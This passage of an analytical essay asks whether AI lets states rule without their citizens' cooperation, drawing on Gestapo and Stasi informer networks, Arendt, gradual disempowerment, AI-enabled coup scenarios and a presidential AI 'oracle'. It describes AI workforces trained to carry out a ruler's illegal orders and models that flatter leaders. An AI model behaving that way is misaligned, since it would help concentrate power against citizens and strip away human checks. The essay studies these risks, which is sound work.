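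This is closer than the war figures to the trade-off Mann suspected, but it is a trade-off within the state. The Soviet leadership lost efficiency because it distrusted its own officials, whether or not ordinary people were cooperating.

### The Gestapo's unpaid help

The historian Ian Kershaw applied Mann's terms to Nazi Germany in *The Nazi State*. In his view, infrastructural power sustains a normal modern state, and rulers resort to despotic power where infrastructural power is weak or fails. A capitalist country that depends on despotic power is therefore an "exceptional state". On this view a state would hardly ever have much of both, because it would use one to make up for a lack of the other.

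Germany in 1933 does not fit this very well. Parliamentary government had broken down, but the Nazis took over a working administration, with efficient tax offices, railways and registers of residents. Kershaw finds Mann's model useful but limited, because it cannot distinguish one type of exceptional state from another. He also objects to grouping Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union together as "totalitarian", because they had different economies and aims and each regarded the other as its enemy. Mann's authoritarian category has the same weakness, since it also groups them together.

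The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, was small, which is not what one would expect if despotism were a substitute for reach. In *Social Penetration and Police Action*, Klaus-Michael Mallmann calculated from personnel records that it had one officer for every 25,000 inhabitants in Prussia in 1935, and one for about 10,500 in the more industrial state of Saxony. The force had 31,374 officers in January 1944, but by then they covered much of occupied Europe. In France the German security police numbered about 2,200, and only a quarter of them were trained investigators. The Düsseldorf branch complained in 1935 that a shortage of resources made successful work almost impossible.

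Ordinary people made up for the shortage by informing on others. Mallmann reports that, in studies of four German regions, private denunciations led to 55 to 80 per cent of charges for critical remarks about the regime, sexual relations between Jews and other Germans, forbidden contact with foreigners, and listening to foreign radio. In 1937, people reported 17,168 violations of the law against critical remarks. No law required anyone to inform. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, planned a "people's information service" with penalties for those who kept quiet, but the regime dropped the idea in 1939 because it feared undermining national solidarity. Denunciations peaked in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was losing the war.

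Historians now describe the Gestapo as a reactive organisation that waited for outsiders to come to it. Gellately (2015), in *The Gestapo*, a review of a book by Frank McDonough, recalls that people who had lived through the period used to assure him that the Gestapo was everywhere. The historian Robert Gellately did much to establish the newer picture from case files. The Nazis burned most Gestapo records, but about 70,000 files survived by chance in Düsseldorf, 19,000 in Würzburg and 12,000 in Speyer. A University of Oregon summary gives his figures on friendly relations between Germans and Polish labourers, which the regime prohibited. Voluntary denunciations were the largest single source of information in almost all of the three regions he sampled, and the Gestapo's own observation produced none.

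These findings are limited because the offences mostly took place in private, where a neighbour or relative was the most likely witness, and the surviving files come from the west and south of the country. Against underground organisations, the Gestapo relied more on paid or coerced informers who could join them. Mallmann distinguishes informers, who did what the police wanted, from denouncers, who often wanted something from the police, such as the removal of a rival or a disliked neighbour. He calls the result "society harnessing the state and the state harnessing society".

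Mann's later account of infrastructural power also describes influence that runs both ways between state and society, though denunciation gave people outside the elite no say in state policy. A woman could get her husband arrested by reporting what he said about Hitler at dinner, but she could not change the law that way, and she would have become a suspect herself if she had tried to organise other wives to change it.

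Relying on tip-offs also caused problems for the police. According to The Irish Times' *Careless whispers*, a study of Augsburg court files found that three-quarters of cases in 1933 began with somebody overhearing anti-Nazi comments in a pub. By 1939 the figure was a tenth, because Germans had learned not to make such comments in public. In a sample from the Würzburg area, only 20 per cent of the cases that started with a tip-off went to court. The Gestapo could imprison people without trial, so this low rate understates what the tips achieved. Hitler himself complained about a country of informers, but Gellately writes that the regime eventually decided it was better to have too many tips than too few.

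It is harder to say how far the denouncers supported the regime. Gellately, in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany*, argues that the evidence should make historians rethink what they mean by willingness, consent and support in a modern dictatorship. A man who reports his neighbour to settle a quarrel about a fence may care nothing for National Socialism, but he is still cooperating, since he could have kept quiet.

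### The Stasi and the limits of more police

The Gestapo's history suggests that a dictatorship needs its citizens' help when it is short of police. East Germany's rulers, by contrast, had plenty of police. In 1989 the Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of about 16.4 million people, or one for every 180 inhabitants. That was nearly 140 times the density of the Gestapo in Prussia in 1935. The two forces are not strictly comparable, since Stasi staff also spied abroad and guarded officials and buildings, but adjusting for this would not close the gap.

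The Stasi ran more informers than it had staff. The usual estimate is between 170,000 and 190,000 unofficial collaborators in 1989, though some historians put the number nearer to 110,000. Even the low figure means roughly one for every 150 people. More officers created work for more informers. An officer could open letters and tap telephones, but he could not sit unnoticed in a church discussion group or a writers' circle. Somebody also had to read, summarise and file whatever came in.

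East Germany's ruling Socialist Unity Party had 2.3 million members, about one adult in five or six. Many had joined to get a better job. Even members who attended meetings without conviction helped make the party present in every factory, school and block of flats.

### Four ways a state keeps a dictatorship in place

These cases help explain why some authoritarian regimes last so long. Much of the research on this looks at ruling parties, elections and parliaments, but Slater and Fenner argue that the state matters more than any of these. They separate the regime (the people and rules that govern) from the state (the apparatus through which they govern), and name four "infrastructural mechanisms" by which the state stabilises a regime.

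1. Coercing rivals. The state's police, courts and army can watch, imprison or split up the people who might replace its rulers.
2. Extracting revenue. A regime with a steady income can pay its soldiers and reward its supporters even in a bad year.
3. Registering citizens. A government that knows who lives where can conscript, tax and ration, and it can notice who is missing.
4. Cultivating dependence. People who get their job, flat or pension from the state have a great deal to lose by opposing it.

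The mechanisms support one another. A register makes it easier to collect taxes, taxes pay the police, and a register that also controls access to food or housing lets officials punish people without arresting them. Soviet procurement in the Second World War worked partly in this way. According to Harrison, the economy held together partly because the food system did not let farmers deny food to the towns.

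People who depend on the state risk more by refusing to cooperate with it. An East German teacher might get her flat and salary from the state and need its approval for her daughter to go to university. Nobody was physically forcing her to help the Stasi, but she could lose all of this if she refused. Some people did refuse, but the state only needed enough people, in enough places, to decide that the risk was too great.

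Slater and Fenner claim that no other institution can match state agencies at these tasks. The distinction between state agencies and other institutions is less clear in the Communist cases, where the ruling party supervised the state's officials, handed out jobs and collected information. The evidence better fits their other main point, that historical forces shape state power over a long time and a regime depends heavily on the apparatus it inherits. The Nazis inherited theirs from the German Empire and the Weimar Republic, and could not have built it in the six years before the war.

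### Does despotism help or harm reach?

A despotic regime may have a strong state because it inherited one. Scholars have found evidence both for and against the idea that despotic rule then makes that state stronger over time, with some finding that it makes the state weaker.

The case for despotism relies largely on north-east Asia. In South Korea under military rule, officials could redistribute credit, build factories and move people without waiting for a parliament to agree, and the country industrialised within a generation. In 1968, after North Korean commandos tried to kill the president, the government gave every adult a registration number, a measure that a democracy might have debated for years. A ruler who does not have to negotiate can also overrule landlords or regional bosses who would otherwise keep the state's agents out.

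Military rule in Nigeria had a different outcome. The political scientist John Lucas used General Ibrahim Babangida's government (1985–1993) to describe a tension between despotic and infrastructural power. Babangida wanted civilian politicians to connect his government to the country, but on his own terms. In 1989 he rejected every group that had applied to become a political party and set up two parties himself. The army repeatedly changed the rules about who could stand for office. In June 1993 it annulled a presidential election meant to complete the return to civilian rule, and two months later Babangida stepped down amid strikes and protests. Because the army could disqualify politicians overnight, they had little reason to build organisations that would tie distant districts to the capital, which made them less useful to Babangida.

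Evidence from Southeast Asia suggests that competitive national elections can extend state institutions, as people expect dictators to do. This can happen in three ways. Parties that need votes everywhere build mass organisations that reach into villages. Governments register marginalised people they had ignored, because people must be registered to vote. National politicians also gain a reason to assert central authority in places that local strongmen control. In the Philippines in 1951, for instance, Defence Secretary Ramon Magsaysay used soldiers to protect voting from the private armies of local bosses.

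The same evidence suggests, though, that elections have these effects only when many people are politically organised and active. Where voters are passive, candidates can buy the support of the strongmen and leave them in place. Nigeria lacked a similar condition. In both settings, the growth of the state's reach depended on whether large numbers of people had a reason to take part.

Despotism can therefore increase or reduce a state's reach into society. It removes opponents who could block the state, but it also drives off or silences people who could inform and assist it. Which effect is larger seems to depend on how much the rulers need the cooperation of people who can refuse it. They need fairly little to count the population or build a motorway, but a great deal to root out private dissent or keep a war economy in balance.

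Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and East Germany combined despotic and infrastructural power to a degree no ancient emperor could have approached, so Mann's category of states strong in both has real examples. They did this by enlisting very many people as party members, informers, conscripts and denouncers. In ordinary times, these helpers extended the rulers' reach without gaining any control over them, because each helper dealt with the state alone. Depending on people constrains a ruler mainly when those people can act together.

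On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The authorities had assembled police, soldiers and factory militias in the city, and the Stasi had informers among the protesters. The crowd was too large to arrest, and the security forces let it pass. Within two months citizens had begun to occupy the Stasi's local offices. The staff still had their weapons and files, but they let the citizens in.

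## Why might AI free a state from needing cooperation?

According to the decoupling thesis, AI lets a state's reach grow while its need for cooperation falls. If this is true, a future ruler might survive a day like 9 October 1989 in Leipzig because he would need far fewer people to obey him.

No single work sets the thesis out in full. Assembled from the writers who have argued for parts of it, it runs as follows:

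1. To rule a territory, a state needs work, information and compliance from many people outside the ruling elite.
2. Those people can refuse to supply them.
3. Because they can refuse, rulers grant them some influence, such as votes and legal rights, or at least avoid provoking them.
4. AI systems can do the same work, and rulers can make those systems obey.
5. Rulers therefore stop needing the people, and the influence that people had won by being needed disappears.

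The third step holds mainly for people who can refuse to cooperate as a group, which the Gestapo's denouncers could not do. The thesis therefore predicts that people would lose the most where workers, taxpayers and soldiers have organised, usually in democracies. Dictatorships that already get cooperation easily have less to gain from AI.

### Arendt's exception

The political theorist Hannah Arendt stated the core of the idea long before modern AI. *On Violence* (Arendt, 1970) uses "power" to mean people's ability to act together. Power belongs to a group, and a leader has it only while the group supports him. Violence depends on weapons and tools, so up to a point a ruler can use it without many supporters. But even a tyrant "needs helpers in the business of violence".

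Arendt draws her evidence from revolutions. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, so improvements in weapons have made little difference to whether revolutions succeed. The outcome depends on whether police and soldiers are willing to use the weapons. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons changed hands within hours. During the French unrest of May 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals in Germany. Arendt argues that he went to get their support and made concessions in return, since he would not have needed to go if he could have commanded them.

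Arendt concludes that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs a secret police and its informers. In her view, only robot soldiers could change this, by allowing "one man with a push button" to destroy anyone he pleased. She took the possibility seriously partly because the engineer M. W. Thring had predicted that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. Thring was wrong about the date, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

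Arendt's exception is narrower than the decoupling thesis. A ruler could kill people with a push button, but he couldn't use it to assess their taxes or find out where they live. She also held that violence can destroy power but never create it. In Mann's terms, robot soldiers would add to a ruler's despotic power, since he would no longer have to bargain with his army. They would add less to his infrastructural power, since he would still need people to gather information about his subjects. For the full thesis to hold, AI must also replace clerks, inspectors and informers.

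The political theorist Roger Berkowitz applied the passage to drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He concedes that even a tyrant with drones depends on the people who build, program and maintain them, but he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves much more easily than soldiers who arrest and kill dissenters. This amends the second step, because a ruler who still needs many people can become safer if few of them would ever think of refusing to do their jobs.

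### When the state stops needing taxpayers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from armies to the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think states, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting, and partly because they need human labour and thought to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without human labour and thought. This also means nobody can directly test what would happen in one.

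Kulveit and colleagues trace the effect on the state through taxes, security forces and law. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their people largely because they needed their taxes and military service. If AI produced most of an economy's output, governments could live on taxes on AI profits and would have less reason to keep their citizens educated and productive. Police and soldiers restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders, and because it can't treat the population they come from too badly. Automation would weaken both restraints. In law, officials and judges now use their own judgement when they apply rules to people, and AI systems that drafted and interpreted the rules would leave them less room for it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that a government would then lose less by rolling back civil liberties.

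This could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI to keep up with rival countries, to save money, and because software does not take bribes or build up a following of its own. Elections could continue while politicians relied more and more on AI for advice about what laws to pass and even what the existing law was.

The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and hardly needs to tax its own people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states can be more independent of their citizens and can use the money to keep social elites and the army loyal. But the economist Paul Krugman calls the related idea of a "resource curse" "familiar though controversial", and he applies it to poor economic performance, not dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that the fifth step of the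 thesis does not always hold. Institutions that people won when the state needed them can outlast that need, as Stasavage thinks early assemblies outlasted the weakness of the rulers who called them.

In another respect, the comparison with oil states understates the danger. An oil state can do without most taxpayers, but it still has to pay, flatter and watch a large number of armed men. AI might remove that need too, and oil states provide no precedent for what would happen then.

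Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income in place of lost wages might make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their work. Slater and Fenner list cultivating dependence among the ways a state keeps an authoritarian regime in place. A universal income could create such dependence in a whole population, even if the government that introduced it meant well.

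### A workforce loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who seize power on purpose. It starts from a premise close to Arendt's, that even dictators rely on others. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could build loyalty to one person into an AI workforce.

In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first if the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations. The army needn't be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop the others from intervening. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers'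 jobs. The new ruler could later replace even the allies who helped him.

The report also explains how a state's reach might grow without new laws. Governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could check every permit, expense claim and tax return of his opponents for mistakes, and ignore the same mistakes by his friends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that the arrangement might last. A regime can never be certain its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could ensure the loyalty of AI supporters much more easily, and could store and copy them.

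All this depends on two claims in the fourth step, that AI can do the work and that rulers can make it obey. Forethought is more cautious about the second. It argues that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and that there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. Some developers already aim for this. Anthropic, in a published constitution quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, tells its Claude models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The scenarios also assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, weapons development and administration, and the systems of early 2025 were far from that level.

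### Twenty people and one order

An invented example shows how much obedience matters. A president wants to jail an opponent without legal grounds. The order needs 20 people, including a clerk to find the address, a lawyer to draft the warrant, officers to make the arrest and guards to hold the prisoner. Each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do, and one refusal stops the order.

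| Who carries out the order | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |
| 5 people and 15 AI copies that always comply | 0.95⁵ | 77% |
| 5 people and 15 AI copies that share one disposition and refuse 30% of the time | 0.95⁵ × 0.7 | 54% |
| 5 people and 15 AI systems that each refuse 30% of the time, independently | 0.95⁵ × 0.7¹⁵ | 0.4% |

Twenty people who are each 95 per cent obedient block the order nearly two times out of three. With 15 copies of a compliant AI in their place, the president usually gets his way. In the third row, the AI refuses six times as often as a person would, yet the president still does better with it than with 20 people. This is because the 15 copies either all refuse or all comply, so they make one decision where 15 people would make 15. If the 15 systems decided independently, as in the last row, the order would almost never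 succeed.

Correlated refusal can also hurt the ruler. Suppose he needs any 11 of the 20 to obey in order to clear a square. If all 20 are people who refuse independently, enough of them refuse to stop him only about once in a hundred million attempts. If 15 are copies of the AI that refuses 30 per cent of the time, the operation fails 30 per cent of the time. Shared dispositions therefore weaken the check that a lone objector provides but make a general refusal more likely. Soldiers' decisions are also correlated, because they watch one another, and this is partly why whole units have sometimes held back from firing on crowds.

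One person's refusal to obey matters most where it can stop a catastrophe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could permit the kind of disobedience that human control allowed.

A ruler can also test an AI model in private before he relies on it and choose a different one if it refuses, whereas he learns whether his officers will obey only once he gives them the order. *PowerBench* (2026), which measured how language models respond to requests for help in shifting power, found average refusal rates from 1.3 to 35.2 per cent across models. The president succeeds 76 per cent of the time when the most compliant of these models replaces the AI in the third row, and 50 per cent of the time when the least compliant does.

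Mixing models from several companies might seem to restore some independence. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a reason for doubt. They put 64 trading scenarios to seven language models and removed the part of each decision that a sensible response to the price would explain. What was left over was still correlated between models, more strongly so for more capable ones, and having the same developer made no significant difference. If *N* models each have leftover variance *σ*² and the average correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance of their average is

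(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*².

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In this experiment the variance for one model was 0.021, and no number of additional models could bring it below 0.010. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models make similar mistakes, although in that study the mistakes were more similar among models from the same company. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models were much better than people at choosing the same action but much worse at choosing different ones.

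None of these experiments measured refusal, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether their result holds outside financial markets. The wide range of results in *PowerBench* suggests that models differ more in what they refuse than in the mistakes they make. A ruler free to choose his supplier could then pick a more compliant model. The variation would be a safeguard only if someone else, such as a legislature or a court, could require the use of several models, including those that refuse more often.

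### Signs of real decoupling

A government that replaces half its tax inspectors with software has not necessarily decoupled itself from society. It may simply rely more on banks and employers. Three developments together would be good evidence that a state really had stopped needing cooperation:

1. Its reach grows while the cooperation it receives falls.
2. It withdraws concessions that it once made to the people who cooperated.
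3. When people withhold their cooperation, the state no longer suffers for it.

To establish how far a state's reach has grown, researchers could compare districts as Soifer recommends, and set the results against the work and information that officials, local intermediaries, informers, service users and firms still supply. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, suggests asking how many people must cooperate before a government can use force. That number is useful, but Berkowitz's point about electricians means that it also matters who these people are.

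Withdrawn concessions are harder to interpret, because governments cut pensions and restrict unions for many reasons. The strongest evidence would be a government that took rights away from a group whose work AI had replaced but let a similar group, whose work it still needed, keep theirs. The Norwegian example suggests that such a withdrawal could take decades, or not happen.

The most direct evidence of whether a state needs people's cooperation is what happens when they withhold it. If border guards went on strike and the border worked as usual, they would clearly have lost their leverage. But such tests are rare, and workers who expect to lose don't strike. A long period without strikes could mean that people are content, that they are frightened, or that they know the state can manage without them.

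### Objections in outline

AI may change whom the state depends on without making it less dependent. The forum essay accepts that autonomous forces would still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. A handful of companies that supply a government's AI could also bargain with it more easily than thousands of separate officials could. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that a ruler whose AI systems route reports and draft decisions would eventually become a prisoner of his own administration, because those systems would determine what he knew, as secretariats did at imperial courts.

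Its example is an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients and presumed that the debts were correct. Automation hid the harm to people from ministers until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission. According to the paper, an office full of clerks would have collapsed under the complaints much earlier. The case supports both the decoupling thesis and the objection to it. The government could press on with a bad policy because it needed fewer clerks, but it also lost the warnings that clerks would have passed on.

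AI may also increase the amount of cooperation a state needs. When East Germany hired more secret police, it needed more informers to supply them with information. A ministry that automates benefit decisions needs accurate records on far more people, staff to correct the errors, and claimants who will use the system. However, much of this new cooperation would consist of data that people give off by carrying a phone or paying by card, which is difficult to withhold because they don't notice giving it.

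Finally, AI may strengthen society as much as the state. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that giving everyone an AI that actively represents their political interests could fix many of the problems of overseeing an AI-run government. It accepts, though, that governments may lose interest in citizens whose labour has no economic value, and that power could then concentrate among owners of capital, business executives and officials.

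That would work only if the AI would help the citizen against the authorities. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations from seven families by asking for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time, although in most cases they engaged with the reasons why the rule did not deserve obedience. The requests differ from those in *PowerBench*, so the refusal rates are not strictly comparable. Still, AI may at present be less likely to help a citizen resist an illegitimate authority than to help an official extend one.

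## Can AI replace officials who might refuse or shirk?

Most of the 20 people who could have stopped the president from jailing his opponent were officials. Officials seldom refuse an order openly. More often they carry it out late or badly, or drop it, and a ruler may never find out which. AI would free him from depending on officials only if it did their work without refusing or shirking.

### What officials can withhold

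The economic historian Avner Greif uses the term administrative power for the leverage that administrators have when a ruler needs them to implement policy. *The Impact of Administrative Power on Political and Economic Developments* (2008) argues that if administrators can refuse at little cost to themselves, a sensible ruler chooses policies they will accept. A medieval European king who relied on nobles and self-governing towns to collect taxes and raise troops could not easily seize their property, because he would have needed them to carry out the seizure. In Greif's account, the assemblies of the period represented people with this sort of power, so constitutional limits on rulers grew partly out of rulers' dependence on their administrators.

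Greif's argument implies that AI would matter most to rulers whose administrators are independent. A despot whose officials depend entirely on him would gain less control by replacing them with AI than a president whose civil servants have legal protection and their own opinions.

Modern civil servants have less visible leverage than lords who owned castles. The political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates described it in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), a study of American public employees. An official may do less because he would rather not work (leisure-shirking) or because he disagrees with the policy (dissent-shirking). He may also sabotage the policy by deliberately producing results that undermine it.

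Using surveys of federal employees and studies of police officers and social workers, Brehm and Gates found that most officials worked hard, and that their supervisors had little influence on this compared with the officials' own view of the job and the example of their colleagues. A government therefore gets a lot of work from its officials without having to enforce it, and could lose that work by driving them away. The finding also suggests that using AI to watch existing staff would achieve less than a ruler might hope. But the human supervisors in these studies had little time, and constant, cheap supervision by AI might work differently.

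### From checking memos to controlling the executive

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, describes how AI could give an American president control over his officials. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive authority belongs to the president, so he must be able to control everyone who exercises it. Lawyers have argued for two centuries about whether this lets him fire the heads of independent agencies. Rozenshtein thinks the practical obstacle has always been greater than the legal one. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and nothing would happen. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and career staff can "slow-roll" directives, misread them, or simply not know what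 the president wants.

Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four of them extend what a president can do, through near-permanent emergencies, automatic law enforcement, mass persuasion, and national security systems too secret and too fast for Congress to check. The fifth is control over how officials use all these powers, and it could develop as follows:

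1. Software reads what officials write. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending, asked federal employees to describe their week's accomplishments. According to Rozenshtein, it used one of Meta's language models to judge whether their work was essential.
2. Developers train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, so that it can predict what he would want.
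3. Officials have to put their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model before they act.
4. The model gives answers on matters the president has never considered. Even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 issues, but the model would have a view on wetlands permits and organic food labels. White House staff would show him a sample of its answers now and then and correct it.
5. The model decides individual cases, such as pension claims, visas and import duties. Rozenshtein guesses that such cases make up 99 per cent of what the executive does by volume, though not by importance.

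Officials lose most of their leverage once they must clear their decisions with an AI model. If the White House only reads a civil servant's emails, she still makes the decision and can make one the president would dislike. Once she needs the model's clearance, she can resist only by refusing openly or by misdescribing the case to it. When the model decides cases itself, she has no part in them.

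Rozenshtein claims only that the model would be more faithful to the president than people are, which it could be while still making many mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer of management passes on 90 per cent of what the president wants. After six layers, 53 per cent (0.9⁶) is left, so a model that gets his wishes right 80 per cent of the time would be a large improvement there. Two layers below him, where 81 per cent gets through, it would add nothing. Rozenshtein likewise thinks the model would be least useful in the president's own office and most useful in remote parts of the bureaucracy.

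Some of the 47 per cent that goes missing is useful, because it includes experts correcting mistakes, lawyers stopping illegal orders and officials showing mercy. Rozenshtein points out that Congress set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to ignore minor cases. If software enforced every rule, the law would become much more severe without any legislator voting for the change. Mann expected a state with more infrastructural power to gain despotic power over individuals, and this is one way that could happen.

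### Objections to a presidential oracle

Rozenshtein had described the model as an "oracle" that officials would have to consult. In a recorded conversation, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told him he doubted that a president's preferences are stable enough to train such a model. Goldsmith gave the example of an American attack on a boat near Venezuela, in which a commander ordered a second strike. Trump said afterwards that he would not have wanted it. Rozenshtein thought Trump would have approved the strike if it brought no bad publicity, which nobody could have known beforehand. He conceded that AI would help least with such prominent decisions.

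Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation. When officials from different agencies meet, they bring up facts that the president did not know and his past speeches could not contain. Rozenshtein replied that whether government needs such meetings is an empirical question. Goldsmith then suggested that a well-informed president might prefer models that reflected the judgement of his chosen defence secretary or secretary of state. Rozenshtein agreed, and thought that this would still strengthen the president. But it would strengthen him less, because a model that imitates a defence secretary also imitates the secretary's disagreements with the White House.

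Goldsmith's main doubt was whether the US government is competent to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepted that it could not build the complete version but thought some parts would be easy. A model could score every asylum application, and a president could set the threshold to reject or accept nearly everyone. That setting would replace the judgement of thousands of asylum officers. This is a more realistic danger than an oracle for the whole executive, because the cases already arrive in a standard form.

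The two also disagreed about whether such control would be bad. Goldsmith pointed out that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and that an AI bound by law would hardly make him a dictator. Rozenshtein answered that nobody is sure how to bind an AI by law, and that people should imagine the other party using the same system. In Mann's terms, a president with perfect control over his staff would still have to negotiate with Congress, the courts and voters, so he would not have the Red Queen's power. But he would have escaped the check provided by officials who might think an order illegal or foolish.

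Jason DiNapoli, an American army lawyer, expects the president to gain more by drawing information upwards than by sending his preferences down, and thinks Rozenshtein has the direction of the change wrong. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he imagines a model in the Oval Office connected to separate AI agents for defence, the treasury and so on, each working from its own classified and public data. Most current rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't bind the president, although privacy and presidential records laws would still apply. Officials would still make their own decisions but lose much of their influence over what the president hears. DiNapoli's main worry is that a model that flatters its user could become an echo chamber at the top of the government.

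### How much governments have handed over

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year. The combined list for 2025, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released on GitHub in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the increase as 105 per cent, from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives it as 69 per cent because it uses a larger total for 2024. Part of the rise comes from better reporting. NASA's count went from 18 uses to 425, but the agency told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that its actual use of AI had not changed much.

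Most of the uses are not yet in full operation. The counts below come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is rebuilt from OMB's data. The last row counts the remaining uses.

| Stage | Uses |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage given | 338 |

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies have deployed or piloted 1,818 uses of AI. That figure matches the table only if it includes the 338 uses with no stage listed, so 1,480 is a safer count.

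Even a deployed system may leave every decision to a person. Most large agencies have given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, but an official who drafts letters with a chatbot can still refuse to send them. The list's "high-impact" category comes closest to AI-run administration. It covers 445 uses in which AI output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 114 at the Justice Department. OMB requires minimum risk practices for these uses, but agencies reported a working human failsafe for only 37 and an established way to appeal for only 16. For about 70 per cent they reported nothing, though the safeguards may still exist.

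The "principal basis" test also lets agencies leave out systems that heavily guide an official. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies treated as risky in 2024 but not in 2025, including some that sort threats at FBI field offices. For more than half, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge when a system informs a person who then decides. An official who approves whatever the software recommends counts as the decision-maker and could in principle refuse. How often officials refuse would show whether they are still a check.

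The list also has large gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) doesn't require agencies to describe common commercial products individually. The total leaves out the Defense Department, parts of the intelligence community and anything DOGE did. Some of the largest labour savings may be among these omissions. Rozenshtein says that in Project Maven, a military programme for analysing video, 20 people with AI now do work that used to take 2,000.

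A few of the listed tools resemble an early stage of Rozenshtein's oracle. The Administration for Children and Families, a health department agency, uses two of them to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's executive orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, suggested using AI more widely to keep agencies "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". The agency's two tools compare documents with written orders. They don't predict the president's views on subjects he has never mentioned, and people still decide what to do with the flagged documents.

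The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced a much more ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, promised to move half of the government's sectors and services to AI agents within two years. These agents are systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying that the government would use them for "autonomous execution and decision-making". It would judge ministers partly on how fast they adopted the technology.

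The UAE's programme has so far mostly produced plans. Strategic work began in August with a workshop for more than 100 officials, under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). In September the cabinet got an AI adviser (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). In October Dubai was still preparing to assess hundreds of possible uses in 33 government bodies (The National, *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*, 2026). The federal cabinet approved a full strategy only in late November. Its targets include training 80,000 federal employees and halving the time that government operations take, and 17 companies and organisations have joined as the first partners (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). The government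 has not said how many decisions AI makes without an official.

The UAE's rulers already appoint and dismiss officials as they like, so by Greif's argument they have little control to gain. They present the plan as a way to work faster and cut costs. The plan begins with training because they still need their staff to make it work. American officials have less reason to help. Brookings suggests that DOGE made them more hesitant about AI by linking it to job cuts.

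In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, but the decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. Germany has gone further in practice, with less publicity. Since 2017 its law has allowed tax offices to issue assessments that no official has looked at. Software checks each return and passes it to staff if it is unusual or if the taxpayer has written an explanation in a special box. The software mostly follows fixed rules, so it is closer to a calculator than to an agent. But it decides the remaining cases alone, so no tax inspector has the chance to shirk or refuse in them.

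### Do machines follow dishonest orders more often?

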